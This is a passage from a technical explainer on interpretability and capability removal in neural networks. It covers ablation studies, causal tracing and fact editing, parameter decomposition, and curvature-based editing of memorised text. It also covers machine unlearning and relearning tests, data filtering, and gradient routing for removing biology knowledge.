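Even large and selective damage doesn't show what a part was doing, because the part may only supply something the capability needs. Bair and colleagues point out that Nikankin and colleagues had already studied, in 2024, the two mathematics heads whose removal does the most damage. One tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. If these heads fetch the numbers, the arithmetic may happen somewhere else, and removing them would still ruin it.

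A part may also help the model to give its answer in the required form. Bair and colleagues ran their search on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the five best candidates for each subject lowered the score by only 0.5, 3.2 and 2.6 points. In the two smaller Llama models, one or two heads accounted for most of the drop on all three subjects. Switching off just one of these heads also lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on dozens of ordinary subjects, to about the guessing rate. The heads apparently help with multiple-choice questions of this kind, whatever the subject, rather than storing the model's dangerous knowledge.

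Some tasks are also more fragile than others. Suppose damage anywhere in the network lowers the chance of getting each step of a problem right from 99% to 90%. Accuracy on one-step questions falls by nine points, but accuracy on eight-step problems falls from 92% to 43%. GSM8K problems take several steps, and GSM8K scores fell the most of the eight benchmarks when Bair and colleagues switched off random heads. Fragility can't explain their main result, because accuracy on the short calculations fell even more when they switched off the mathematics heads and didn't fall at all when they switched off random ones.

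Neuropsychologists deal with fragility by looking for a *double dissociation*, in which one patient's injury impairs the first task and spares the second, while another patient's injury does the reverse. If the first task were just more fragile, the second patient's pattern should not occur. The same reasoning applies to heads, and Bair and colleagues report an instructive case among the universal heads of Llama-3.2-3B. HumanEval is a second programming test, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a text.

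| Head switched off (first layer) | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 22 | −22.1 | −15.8 | −20.1 | −23.4 |
| Head 23 | −2.9 | −34.8 | −3.7 | −37.6 |

Removing head 22 lowers the GSM8K score more than removing head 23 does, and the reverse is true for MBPP. A double dissociation like this rules out the idea that one benchmark is just more fragile, but it doesn't show that each head serves the capability its benchmark is meant to test, which would be mathematics for head 22 and programming for head 23. Removing head 23 hardly affects the score on the other programming test and lowers the HellaSwag score most, which is a reason not to call it a programming head.

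Jonas and Kording made a similar point in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated an old computer chip running three video games and removed its transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped only one game. But each transistor is part of some elementary operation, which one game may happen to need when the others don't, so a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong is not dedicated to that game.

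A defender of localisation can reply that engineers designed the chip to run any program, whereas training might well give parts of a network specialised jobs. One can also tell the cases apart by testing the part on new tasks that need the same capability. The mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B pass this test on at least two datasets, and head 23 in the smaller model fails it as a programming head. But a head could pass whether it calculates or fetches the numbers, so one has to examine what it does, as Nikankin and colleagues did.

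### Tracing a fact and editing it

If an experiment shows where a network keeps something, that should be a good place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this for facts. They located facts with *causal tracing*, which works by restoring activations instead of removing them. In one of their examples, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of the name "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The experimenter then copies the original activations of a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run and sees how much of the probability returns:

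tracing effect = (restored − noisy) / (original − noisy)

If the copied activations bring the probability back to 0.462, the effect is 0.5.

Meng and colleagues used such tracing results in 2022 to choose which layer their editing method, ROME, should change. ROME alters one weight matrix in a single MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as a false location for a university. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. If tracing finds the best place to edit, edits at a layer should work better for facts with a large tracing effect there. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

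These percentages could be misleading, because ROME succeeded almost everywhere. Its average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also used three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Even an edit they designed to resemble causal tracing, with noise on the name, worked best in the early-to-middle layers regardless of the tracing results.

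In Network A, for example, we can change the answer for (1, 1) through h₁, even though the ablation results suggest changing it through h₂. Zeroing h₂ spoils that answer, while zeroing h₁ leaves it correct. But if we raise h₁'s outgoing weight from 1 to 1.5, the output for (1, 1) becomes 3 − 2 = 1, and the other three answers stay the same. An edit can change an answer without altering the part that produced it, as long as the edit adds enough elsewhere to outweigh that part's contribution.

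Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that, in language models, an edit at one layer may override what several other layers contribute to the residual stream. In their view, causal tracing still shows which activations carry a fact, but which weights to change is a separate question. The result is a problem mainly for the many studies that try to confirm a location by editing there, because a successful edit is weak evidence if edits at other layers would have worked equally well.

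The study covered short factual statements in models of up to 6 billion weights, and its second method of locating facts, zeroing a layer's activations, gave similar results. Arithmetic could be different, because a fact is a single association that an edit can replace with another, while an edit that improved a model's arithmetic would have to work for numbers the experimenter never tried. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter improved SmolLM3's arithmetic by silencing at most three heads, but they found those heads by looking for gains in accuracy, so their result doesn't show whether the heads whose removal does the most damage would also be the best ones to edit.

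## Splitting the weights themselves into mechanisms

The ablation experiments started from units defined by the architecture, such as heads, neurons and layers. But ordinary training doesn't confine a mechanism to one of these units. Even a simple mechanism can involve every weight in a matrix. Switching off one neuron then damages part of that mechanism and parts of several others.

### A matrix that does two jobs

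Much of what a network does is multiply lists of numbers by matrices of weights. Take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), or (2, 1; 1, 2) for short. It turns an input (x₁, x₂) into the output (2x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂). It is also the sum of two simpler matrices:

(2, 1; 1, 2) = 1.5 × (1, 1; 1, 1) + 0.5 × (1, −1; −1, 1)

The 1.5 matrix is a "sum part" that adds the two inputs, multiplies the result by 1.5 and sends it to both outputs. The 0.5 matrix is a "difference part" that halves x₁ − x₂, adds the result to the first output and subtracts it from the second.

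| Input | Sum part | Difference part | Whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

The input (1, 1) uses only the sum part, and (1, −1) uses only the difference part. If we delete the difference part, the matrix still gives the right output for (1, 1), but it outputs (0, 0) for (1, −1). We can't remove just one part by deleting a single weight, because every weight combines contributions from both. The 2 in the top left corner, for example, is 1.5 from the sum part plus 0.5 from the difference part. Setting it to zero changes the two outputs to (1, 3) and (−1, −1), which are both wrong.

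Each part is a *rank-one* matrix, which means that it reduces the input to a single number (here the sum or the difference) and adds a fixed pattern to the output in proportion to that number. In a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, a rank-one part can change all of the roughly 2.4 million entries, but it takes only 3,840 numbers (768 + 3,072) to describe it.

The same matrix also splits by column into two rank-one parts, (2, 0; 1, 0) and (0, 1; 0, 2). If the inputs were always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the network would need only one column part for each input, but it would need both the sum part and the difference part. The best way to split the matrix therefore depends on the inputs the network receives as well as on the matrix itself.

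### More features than dimensions

Splitting weights is harder when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which it can do by giving the features overlapping directions. This is called *superposition*. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) uses a toy network that is trained to compress five input features into two dimensions and then reconstruct all five.

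Suppose the five features point in evenly spaced directions, 72° apart, and the network scores each feature by projecting the two numbers, taken as a vector, onto that feature's direction. If only one feature is on, its own score is 1, its two neighbours score cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and the other two score −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every score and applying relu leaves only the correct feature. But if two features 144° apart are on together, their sum points towards the feature between them. That feature scores 0.62, although it's off, and the two that are on score only 0.19 each. Superposition therefore works best when few features are on at once.

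Zeroing either of the two numbers would disturb at least four of the five features. The usual ways of splitting a matrix don't help either. The best known, *singular value decomposition*, splits a matrix into rank-one parts whose directions are perpendicular, such as the sum and difference parts. Two dimensions allow only two perpendicular directions, so this method can't give each of the five features its own part.

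### What the parts have to satisfy

*Parameter decomposition* allows more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, and uses training to find them. The version that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed at the company Goodfire works like this:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts and a remainder: W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ. Here v is the direction that a part reads and u is the direction that it writes.
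2. For each input, use a helper network to give every part an importance *g* from 0 (the model can do without it) to 1 (the model needs it). The remainder Δ always has importance 0.
3. Multiply each part by a number *m* between *g* and 1. A part with importance 1 has to stay, while a part with importance 0 may stay, shrink or disappear.
4. Run the network with these altered weights and compare its output with the original's. Adjust the parts and the helper network to make the difference smaller, while keeping as few parts important as possible.

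In symbols, training minimises

β₁ D(worst m) + β₂ D(random m) + β₃ Σ gᵖ + β₄ F + β₅ ‖Δ‖²

The βs set how much each term counts. D is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the altered network's probabilities are from the original's and is 0 when they agree. If the original is certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.69 means the altered network gives that token a probability of 50%, and a divergence of 3 means 5%. The third term, with *p* above zero, favours explanations that need few parts. F is a further penalty on parts that many inputs need, which discourages using one rank-one matrix for two unrelated jobs. The last term keeps the remainder small.

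The method is *adversarial* because it uses the "worst *m*". A search procedure, the adversary, uses gradient ascent to look for the combination of removals that changes the output most. It can remove only what is labelled unimportant in the decomposition. An earlier version used random combinations.

A bad way of splitting our matrix shows why the combination matters. Let P = (3, 0; 3, 0), Q = (0, −1; 0, 1) and R = (−1, 2; −2, 1), which add up to (2, 1; 1, 2). P and Q are just a lookup table with an entry for each input. P alone gives the right output for (1, 1), and Q alone gives the right output for (1, −1), so each input seems to need only one part. But for (1, 1), Q contributes (−1, 1) and R contributes (1, −1), which cancel. Removing both leaves the output at (3, 3), while removing only R changes it to (2, 4). The adversary would find this failure. It could not change the output for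 (1, 1) in this way if we had split the matrix into the sum and difference parts, because the difference part contributes zero however much of it we keep.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They split 24 matrices, which hold about 28 million of the weights, and left out the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. The method allowed up to 38,912 parts and used about 10,000. On average, the model needed 205 of these at each token, or about 2%.

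Keeping only the needed parts raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the parts left out still contribute something. The adversary did more damage, with a divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, setting all the weight matrices to zero gives about 67.

Removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore ruins the model. Bushnaq and colleagues want the decomposition to be more robust, but they don't think it should be completely robust, because unused parts add a little interference to the output and a long enough search can find a combination in which these small effects add up. They suggest requiring robustness only to removals that someone might want to make. That seems reasonable for editing, but they have no precise answer to how much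 robustness a faithful description needs.

The adversary also showed that one explanation was too simple. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. A search without the adversary for a small set of sufficient parts found six that gave "her" a probability of 0.895 on their own. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female to the next token, and the other two respond to the verb. When the adversary could choose which of the other parts to put back, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 parts, and even then the adversary lowered the probability to 0.443. The six parts can produce the word by themselves, but they can't override the rest of the network where it favours other words. Any experiment that keeps a few components and removes all the others could be misleading in the same way.

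Many of the parts in the attention layers span several heads. One part in the second layer helps tokens attend to the previous token, and removing it greatly reduced this attention in every head that had much of it. Ablating only the head where the behaviour is strongest would have left some of it in the other heads. It would also have removed whatever else that head does, since only about 60% of its attention goes to the previous token.

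Changing a part can also change the model's behaviour in a chosen way. The researchers picked a part that is active at the start of emoticons and changed its write direction so that the model would continue them with "o", as in the surprised face ":o". This worked, but a LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers say they chose this example because it looked easy.

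### The parts behind one task

Full decomposition takes a lot of compute. Going by its published dimensions, the helper network has roughly 540 million weights, about 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to split. The largest K2-Horizon model has more than 5,000 times as many weights as the language model in this experiment.

Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the resources needed by decomposing only what the network uses on a chosen set of inputs. They put everything else into the remainder Δ, which no longer has to be small. On the chosen inputs, the adversary may remove any amount of Δ, so the parts must carry out the network's computation without it. On other text, Δ always stays in place. This text is still necessary because otherwise the parts could have arbitrary effects outside the chosen set.

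They applied this method to CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, in the same four-layer model. It returned 1,638 parts and took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. They then ran a model made of these parts alone. Its divergence from the original was about 0.6 on CSS and 2 or more on every other language they tried. Given English text, it tended to predict "the" repeatedly.

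A divergence of 0.6 is far from a perfect copy, but the contrast is good evidence that these parts contain much of what the model uses to predict CSS. Removing all of them might not affect only CSS, because many are also active on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey did find some parts specific to CSS, including one that is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. When they removed such parts one at a time, predictions got worse on CSS and stayed the same on other languages.

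The method may also miss duplicate parts, because it searches for the fewest parts that suffice. To test this, Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy network to copy a number using two attention layers, either of which could do this alone. The decomposition left many of the duplicate parts in Δ. Vigouroux and Sharkey also found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS experiment. A network that can compensate for ablation could therefore contain more of a mechanism than the decomposition recovers.

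### Ranking directions by curvature

Ranking the directions in a weight matrix takes less compute than splitting the matrix into separate mechanisms. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) ranks them by *curvature*, the second derivative of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in a given direction.

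The loss on a single memorised passage curves sharply along some directions in the weights, because a small change along them stops the model reciting the passage. But different passages rely on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts, while another has a curvature of 100 for one memorised text and 0 for the rest. Averaged over all the texts, the first has a curvature of 1 and the second only 0.1. Memorised text should therefore be stored in directions with low average curvature.

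To estimate the average, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each matrix, they recorded the activations going in and the derivatives of the loss coming back from the output side. They then found the main directions of each. Any input direction *j* and output direction *i* together define a rank-one part, and

curvature of the part ≈ λᵢ × μⱼ

where μⱼ is the average squared size of the activations along *j*, and λᵢ is the average squared size of the derivatives along *i*. They kept the parts with the highest values until these made up a set share of the total, and deleted the rest.

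They first tested this on an image classifier with 86 million weights. They had given 10% of its training images random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising. After the edit, the classifier gave the random label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. This is strong evidence that the ranking can separate memorised from general computation, at least when the memorised items are arbitrary.

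In the language model OLMo-2-7B, they edited two MLP matrices in each of three layers. Before the edit, the model continued 99.9% of a set of memorised passages word for word. Afterwards it did so for 3.4%, and for 16.1% of a set of historical quotations. Its general predictions got somewhat worse. *Perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Other tasks suffered to very different degrees:

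| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Exact recitation is a fragile test, like problems with many steps, because one wrong token fails it. But the edited model's continuations differed from the memorised passages by about 70% on average, so they were seldom near misses. One early mistake may still have caused the errors that followed it.

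The losses in mathematics were quite specific. On one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On the harder MMLU-Pro, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score hardly changed. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised arithmetic problems or calculates them with directions that few other inputs use. Low average curvature is compatible with both, so not everything at the bottom of the ranking may be memorised. A method for adding any two numbers would be general, but the directions it uses could still rank near the bottom if most text doesn't involve addition.

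It's also unclear how much of the result depends on curvature. A simpler edit, which removed the smallest components of a singular value decomposition, did nearly as well on the 7-billion-weight model. After this edit, the model still recited 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations, at about the same perplexity. On a 1-billion-weight model, the curvature edit was clearly better with quotations, leaving 27.7% compared with 39.6% for the simpler edit. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two rankings may partly coincide, because a matrix's largest components may be where the activations are also largest.

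### Whether the parts are the network's own

Parameter decomposition has less freedom than an arbitrary map from activations to an algorithm, because the parts have to add up to the actual weights and survive removals in many combinations. Different sets of parts might still fit the same network, as different algorithms can. But when Bushnaq and colleagues gave their method between half and four times the usual number of slots, it always used roughly 6,500 to 7,000 parts, whereas methods that decompose activations used more features when given more room. This suggests that the number of parts reflects something in the network.

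The method is less consistent in which parts it finds. Vigouroux and Sharkey compared two full decompositions of the four-layer model, started from different random seeds, using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Even when each part was paired with its best match, the average similarity was only about 0.5. Agreement was stronger in their own decomposition of two short prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with the standard Python abbreviations "np" and "pd".

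Some differences between runs are harmless. The matrix (1, 0; 0, 1), which leaves its input unchanged, is the sum of (1, 0; 0, 0) and (0, 0; 0, 1), and also of 0.5 × (1, 1; 1, 1) and 0.5 × (1, −1; −1, 1). If the network always needs the whole matrix, there is no reason to prefer either split, and only the total is meaningful. Two runs that split it differently would have found the same mechanism and written it in different ways. Vigouroux and Sharkey's toy network contains such a matrix.

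The choice of inputs makes a bigger difference. For the two Python prompts, the targeted method found 77 parts, while the same prompts activate 1,708 parts of the full decomposition. This is probably because parts in the same matrix can merge if they always work together on the chosen inputs, and two prompts provide few cases where they work separately. So there may be no single correct number of parts, for the same reason that our two-by-two matrix had no best split until we knew its inputs.

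A good test is whether the parts predict the effects of changes that the method wasn't trained to predict. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried this on a 12-layer model with 85 million weights, not counting its token tables. They took a part specific to "numpy" and one specific to "pandas", swapped their write directions and adjusted the sizes. The model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", and its predictions for most other text hardly changed. They had picked two pairs of parts in advance as promising, and the swap worked for both. The result shows that the "numpy" and "pandas" parts connect those names to their abbreviations, although other descriptions of the same weights might have predicted it too. Short memorised phrases are also an easy case, so the result is weak evidence about arithmetic or reasoning.

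Even a unique list of parts would not fully explain the mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues can estimate how strongly one part influences another on a given prompt, but they can't yet replace the model with a description that computes the output by itself. To do that, they would also have to explain what happens when several parts feed the same neuron and its nonlinear function combines their contributions.

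## Whether a capability can be removed from the weights

Someone who had found the parts of a network behind a capability could try to delete them. But a model that has stopped doing something may still contain most of what it takes to do it. A capability that a model no longer shows, or never showed, can be in one of three states:

- *Suppressed*: most of the mechanism is still in the weights, but something else in the network stops it from producing answers.
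- *Erased*: the weights once contained the mechanism and no longer do.
- *Never acquired*: training never produced the mechanism.

Blocking a mechanism's output and removing the mechanism can produce the same behaviour. Suppose we add one more weight, *k*, to the end of the exclusive-or network A, so that its output is *k*(h₁ − 2h₂). With *k* = 1, it computes exclusive-or as before. If we set *k* to 0, the output is 0 for every input, but both neurons still respond exactly as before. If we instead set every weight in the network to 0, the output is also always 0, but the mechanism is gone.

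One training step on the input (0, 1), with a target of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, distinguishes the suppressed network from the network of zeros. In the suppressed network, the derivative for *k* is 2 × (0 − 1) × 1 = −2, so *k* rises to 1. Every other derivative contains a factor of *k*, which is zero, so nothing else changes. The network now gets all four inputs right, although it trained on only one of them. In the network of zeros, every derivative is zero, so it can't learn exclusive-or or anything else.

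No prompt makes the suppressed network compute exclusive-or, so strictly speaking it lacks the capability. "Suppressed" describes the network's mechanism, which helps predict how it will respond to more training.

If an erased model had the same weights as one that never trained on the material, the two would differ only in their history. They would have the same capabilities, and there would be nothing left to remove. This suggests that a capability counts as removed when the model is like one that never saw the data.

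### The retraining standard

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, argue that only this standard deserves the name. Someone specifies a *forget set*, the training examples whose influence should disappear, and the result should be indistinguishable from a model retrained on everything else. Since training is partly random, the comparison is between two distributions of models. One common version requires that, for any property a model might have,

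P(retrained model has it) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model has it) + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged. Suppose δ is 0, ε is 0.1, and retrained models answer a certain question correctly 20% of the time. Unlearned models then have to do so between 18.1% and 22.1% of the time.

According to Yoon, Jun and No, much of the work called unlearning in language models has other aims. Some methods make particular answers improbable, while others scramble the model's internal representations of a subject, replace one fact with another, or teach the model to refuse. Researchers usually test how often the model fails to give the old answer, and treat more failures as better. But a model retrained without the relevant data would still get some questions right through guessing or general knowledge. Random guessing scores 25% on a test with four options, so a model that scores 0% must still have information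 about which option is right.

The standard also covers what they call *derived capabilities*. Suppose a developer trained a model on worked mathematics solutions without permission and has to remove their influence. Even if the model refuses to answer those problems, it may still reason better in general because it was trained on the solutions. The retraining standard requires removing that improvement too, unless the model would have had it without them.

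### Untraining and unlearning

What should disappear along with the forget set? Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, separate two goals. *Untraining* undoes the effect of the particular examples in the forget set. *Unlearning* removes the general pattern that those examples represent. Both have a retraining standard, but the data left out are different:

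- untraining should match retraining without the forget set
- unlearning should match retraining without *any* example of the pattern

In their illustration, a model has learned to classify shapes, and the forget set contains two circles and a star. The remaining data include many other circles but few stars. After perfect untraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly, because it can learn about circles from the remaining ones, but it gets the star wrong. After perfect unlearning of circles and stars, it gets all of them wrong.

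How much untraining changes depends on how far the model *memorised* each example:

memorisation = P(right if trained on the example) − P(right if not)

Here "right" means agreeing with the example's label. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "chair", only a model that trained on it would call it a chair, so the score is close to 1. For an ordinary photograph of a cat, the probabilities with and without training on it might be 98% and 97%, giving a score of 0.01. If every example in the forget set has a score near zero and little influence on other examples, perfect untraining leaves the model as it is.

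Yoon, Jun and No use "unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, so their disagreement is partly about terminology. The broader goal is the relevant one for capabilities, since removing the influence of a few sums wouldn't stop a model from adding. The difference also matters in practice. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work by Goel and others (2024) on removing the effects of corrupted training data, in which methods designed for untraining failed badly when the researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples.

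### Removal that requires learning

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove that removal doesn't always just subtract features from a model. In their example, deleting an arbitrarily small part of the data leads retraining to find a feature that the original model never had.

Each training example has a label of +1 or −1 and two kinds of clue to it. The shortcut is a number that always has the same sign as the label. The other clue is the product of two further numbers, a version of exclusive-or, since the product is negative exactly when their signs differ. Suppose the forget set is 1% of the data. In the other 99%, the product agrees with the label but is tiny, only 0.01 in size. In the forget set it has the opposite sign to the label and a size of 0.99. On average, the two groups cancel:

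0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

When trained on all the data, the network therefore never uses the product and relies on the shortcut alone. Without the forget set, nothing cancels the product, and after long enough retraining the shortcut becomes negligible by comparison. This is probably partly because the network builds the product from squared weights, so doubling the product's contribution takes weights only 41% larger, while doubling the shortcut's takes a weight twice as large.

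Dolgova and colleagues also worked out what some common unlearning methods do here. Training on the forget set with random labels, even combined with ordinary training on the remaining data, leaves the shortcut about 50 times as strong as the exclusive-or feature. *Gradient ascent*, which changes the weights to increase the error on the forget set, eventually reaches the right balance but can take nearly as long as retraining from scratch.

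The example is artificial, since the two groups have to cancel exactly, and the results apply to models trained for a very long time. But it shows that matching a retrained model does not always mean only removing something.

In experiments on real images, Dolgova and colleagues removed 20% of a small classifier's training data and compared eight unlearning methods with retraining. They froze each network and trained a new classifier on its activations to recognise flowers. The retrained network reached 90.3% and the original 89.7%, while the unlearned ones ranged from 75.5% to 89.7%. The best-scoring unlearned network still lacked as many of the retrained network's features as the original did. So a method can do well on this test by changing the network very little, and even a large change may not bring it closer to the retrained one.

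### The relearning test

Retraining a large language model to check a removal is usually too expensive, so researchers often use a *relearning test*. They train the model on the removed material again and measure how much training it takes to restore the earlier performance. In the small network with *k* = 0, one example was enough to restore it, because the mechanism had survived.

However, fast recovery can also have an innocent explanation. A model that knows chemistry and medicine may learn biology quickly even if it has never read any. To find out how much of the speed comes from related knowledge, an experimenter needs a control, a similar model that never trained on the removed material:

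excess recovery = recovery of the unlearned model − recovery of the control

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applies this comparison to image classifiers that had unlearned one class of images. On the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image sets, many of them recovered the class well and did better than their controls. On Tiny-ImageNet, more of them recovered poorly or did no better than the control. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports a similar test in which classifiers saw only five images from the forgotten class. After two of the unlearning methods, the classifiers reached 90% accuracy on the class sooner than any of the successful retrained networks. This is good evidence that something specific to the class had survived.

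Slow recovery is ambiguous too. The network of zeros never recovers because it can't learn anything. Fast recovery can also come with damage elsewhere. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, networks unlearned with another method recovered the class within four or five passes through the data, but their accuracy on every other class was 0%. A relearning test should therefore also measure what else the model can do.

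For single facts, retraining on text that doesn't contain them avoids the need for a control. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used a language model that had learned about invented authors and then unlearned ten of them. After further training on questions with the same wording about different authors, the model again gave the forgotten authors' full names. The new text didn't contain those names and the model couldn't have guessed them, so they must still have been in the weights.

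Training on other facts about the forgotten authors restored the names much less. Recovery thus depended more on the form of the sentences than on their topic, so the speed of relearning depends on the text used for retraining as well as on how much has survived. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning it, retraining restored much less.

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) measured how accessible the forgotten knowledge still was before any retraining, and found that this helped predict how much of it each model would recover. The correlation was 0.33 after controlling for how well the model had forgotten and how useful it still was. The measurement didn't predict which facts would come back. One explanation is that unlearning blocks a route that many facts share, so retraining on a few reopens it for the rest.

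### Neurons that hide an answer

Suppression should also be visible inside the network. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, measured how much each neuron, which for them means any single number in a layer's activations, contributes to the right answer:

contribution = activation × derivative of the answer's probability with respect to that activation

An activation of 2 contributes 0.2 if its derivative is 0.1, and −0.2 if its derivative is −0.1. If unlearning erased a fact, the positive contributions to it should shrink. In most of the models that Yang and colleagues examined, the larger change was growth in the negative contributions. Unlearning had left the neurons that support the answer mostly unchanged and made other neurons suppress it. Yang and colleagues call these other neurons *spurious unlearning neurons*.

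The derivative describes only the effect of very small changes, so these measurements are indirect evidence, but the retraining results fit them. Before unlearning, a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights answered 92% of the questions about certain celebrities correctly. After unlearning, its accuracy on the forgotten questions was 0%. Yang and colleagues then retrained it on a tenth of those questions and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose to between 18% and 68%, depending on which of six standard unlearning methods had been used. The researchers treat 33% as the level of random answering, so the lower figures are weak evidence of recovery, but accuracy was well above 33% for four of the six methods.

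They also added a penalty to the unlearning objective that stops the negative contributions from growing. After the same retraining, accuracy rose to only 15%. This supports their explanation, since blocking the growth of spurious neurons reduced recovery. But they had no control model that had never read about these celebrities, so we don't know whether the knowledge was gone or just better hidden.

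### Leaving the data out

If a model would not acquire a capability without certain data, developers can prevent it from doing so by filtering out those data before training, provided the filter catches everything. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on medical knowledge with models whose sizes spanned two orders of magnitude. For the same loss of medical capabilities, removing individual medical tokens harmed other capabilities less than removing whole documents did. Filtering also became more effective with scale, and for the largest models it slowed learning about medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computation.

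The difficulty is labelling the data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it flags is relevant. It therefore discards about 125 harmless documents for every 98 hazardous ones. A less strict filter would discard fewer harmless documents but let more hazardous text through.

### Reserving weights for a subject

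*Gradient routing* is a way to remove a capability without discarding the data. During training, the developer controls which weights each piece of text can change, and so knows which weights learned from a subject and can delete them. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues found that this also captures related material that nobody labelled, an effect they call *absorption*. They trained a language model so that, at positions where the next word was "California", learning in several layers could affect only one number in the residual stream. Afterwards, the words most strongly associated with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed.

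Shilov and colleagues developed a version called *selective gradient masking*. To make biology removable, it works like this:

1. Reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for biology.
2. For text labelled as biology, run the whole network and compute all the derivatives, but set those of the unreserved weights to zero. Only the reserved weights change.
3. For text that is clearly about something else, set the reserved weights to zero while the network makes its prediction. The rest of the network has to manage without them.
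4. For all remaining text, train as usual.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero for good.

A network with two weights shows how steps 2 and 3 work. Its output is (*r* + *f*) times the input, where *f* is the reserved weight, and it starts with *r* = 1 and *f* = 0. A biology example has an input of 1 and a target of 3. The derivative of the loss is −4 for both weights, but masking sets the derivative for *r* to zero, so with a learning rate of 0.1 only *f* changes, to 0.4. A non-biology example has an input of 1 and a target of 2. With *f* switched off, the output is 1 and the derivative for *r* is −2, so *r* rises to 1.2. Deleting *f* now leaves a network that multiplies its input by 1.2, as if it had never been trained on the biology example.

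Mistakes in labelling matter in step 4, because unlabelled biology text can change any weight. Absorption helps here, because once the reserved weights have specialised in a subject, further text on it seems to keep training mainly those weights. When Shilov and colleagues ran text from the subject to be removed through a trained model without any masking, it produced much larger relative changes in the reserved weights than in the others.

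### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

Their main experiment used a model of 254 million weights, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. About 3.7% of those tokens, roughly 137 million, came from articles labelled as biology. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. They compared this model with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter left out only biology articles, and the strict one also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

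For the relearning test, the researchers trained each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. They also expressed each model's losses as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means ordinary training would have reached the same performance with 38% less computation.

| | Biology tokens to relearn | Penalty: biology | Penalty: related subjects | Penalty: general knowledge |
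|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective masking | 92 million | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |
| Weak filter | 85 million | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 96% | 67% | −15% |

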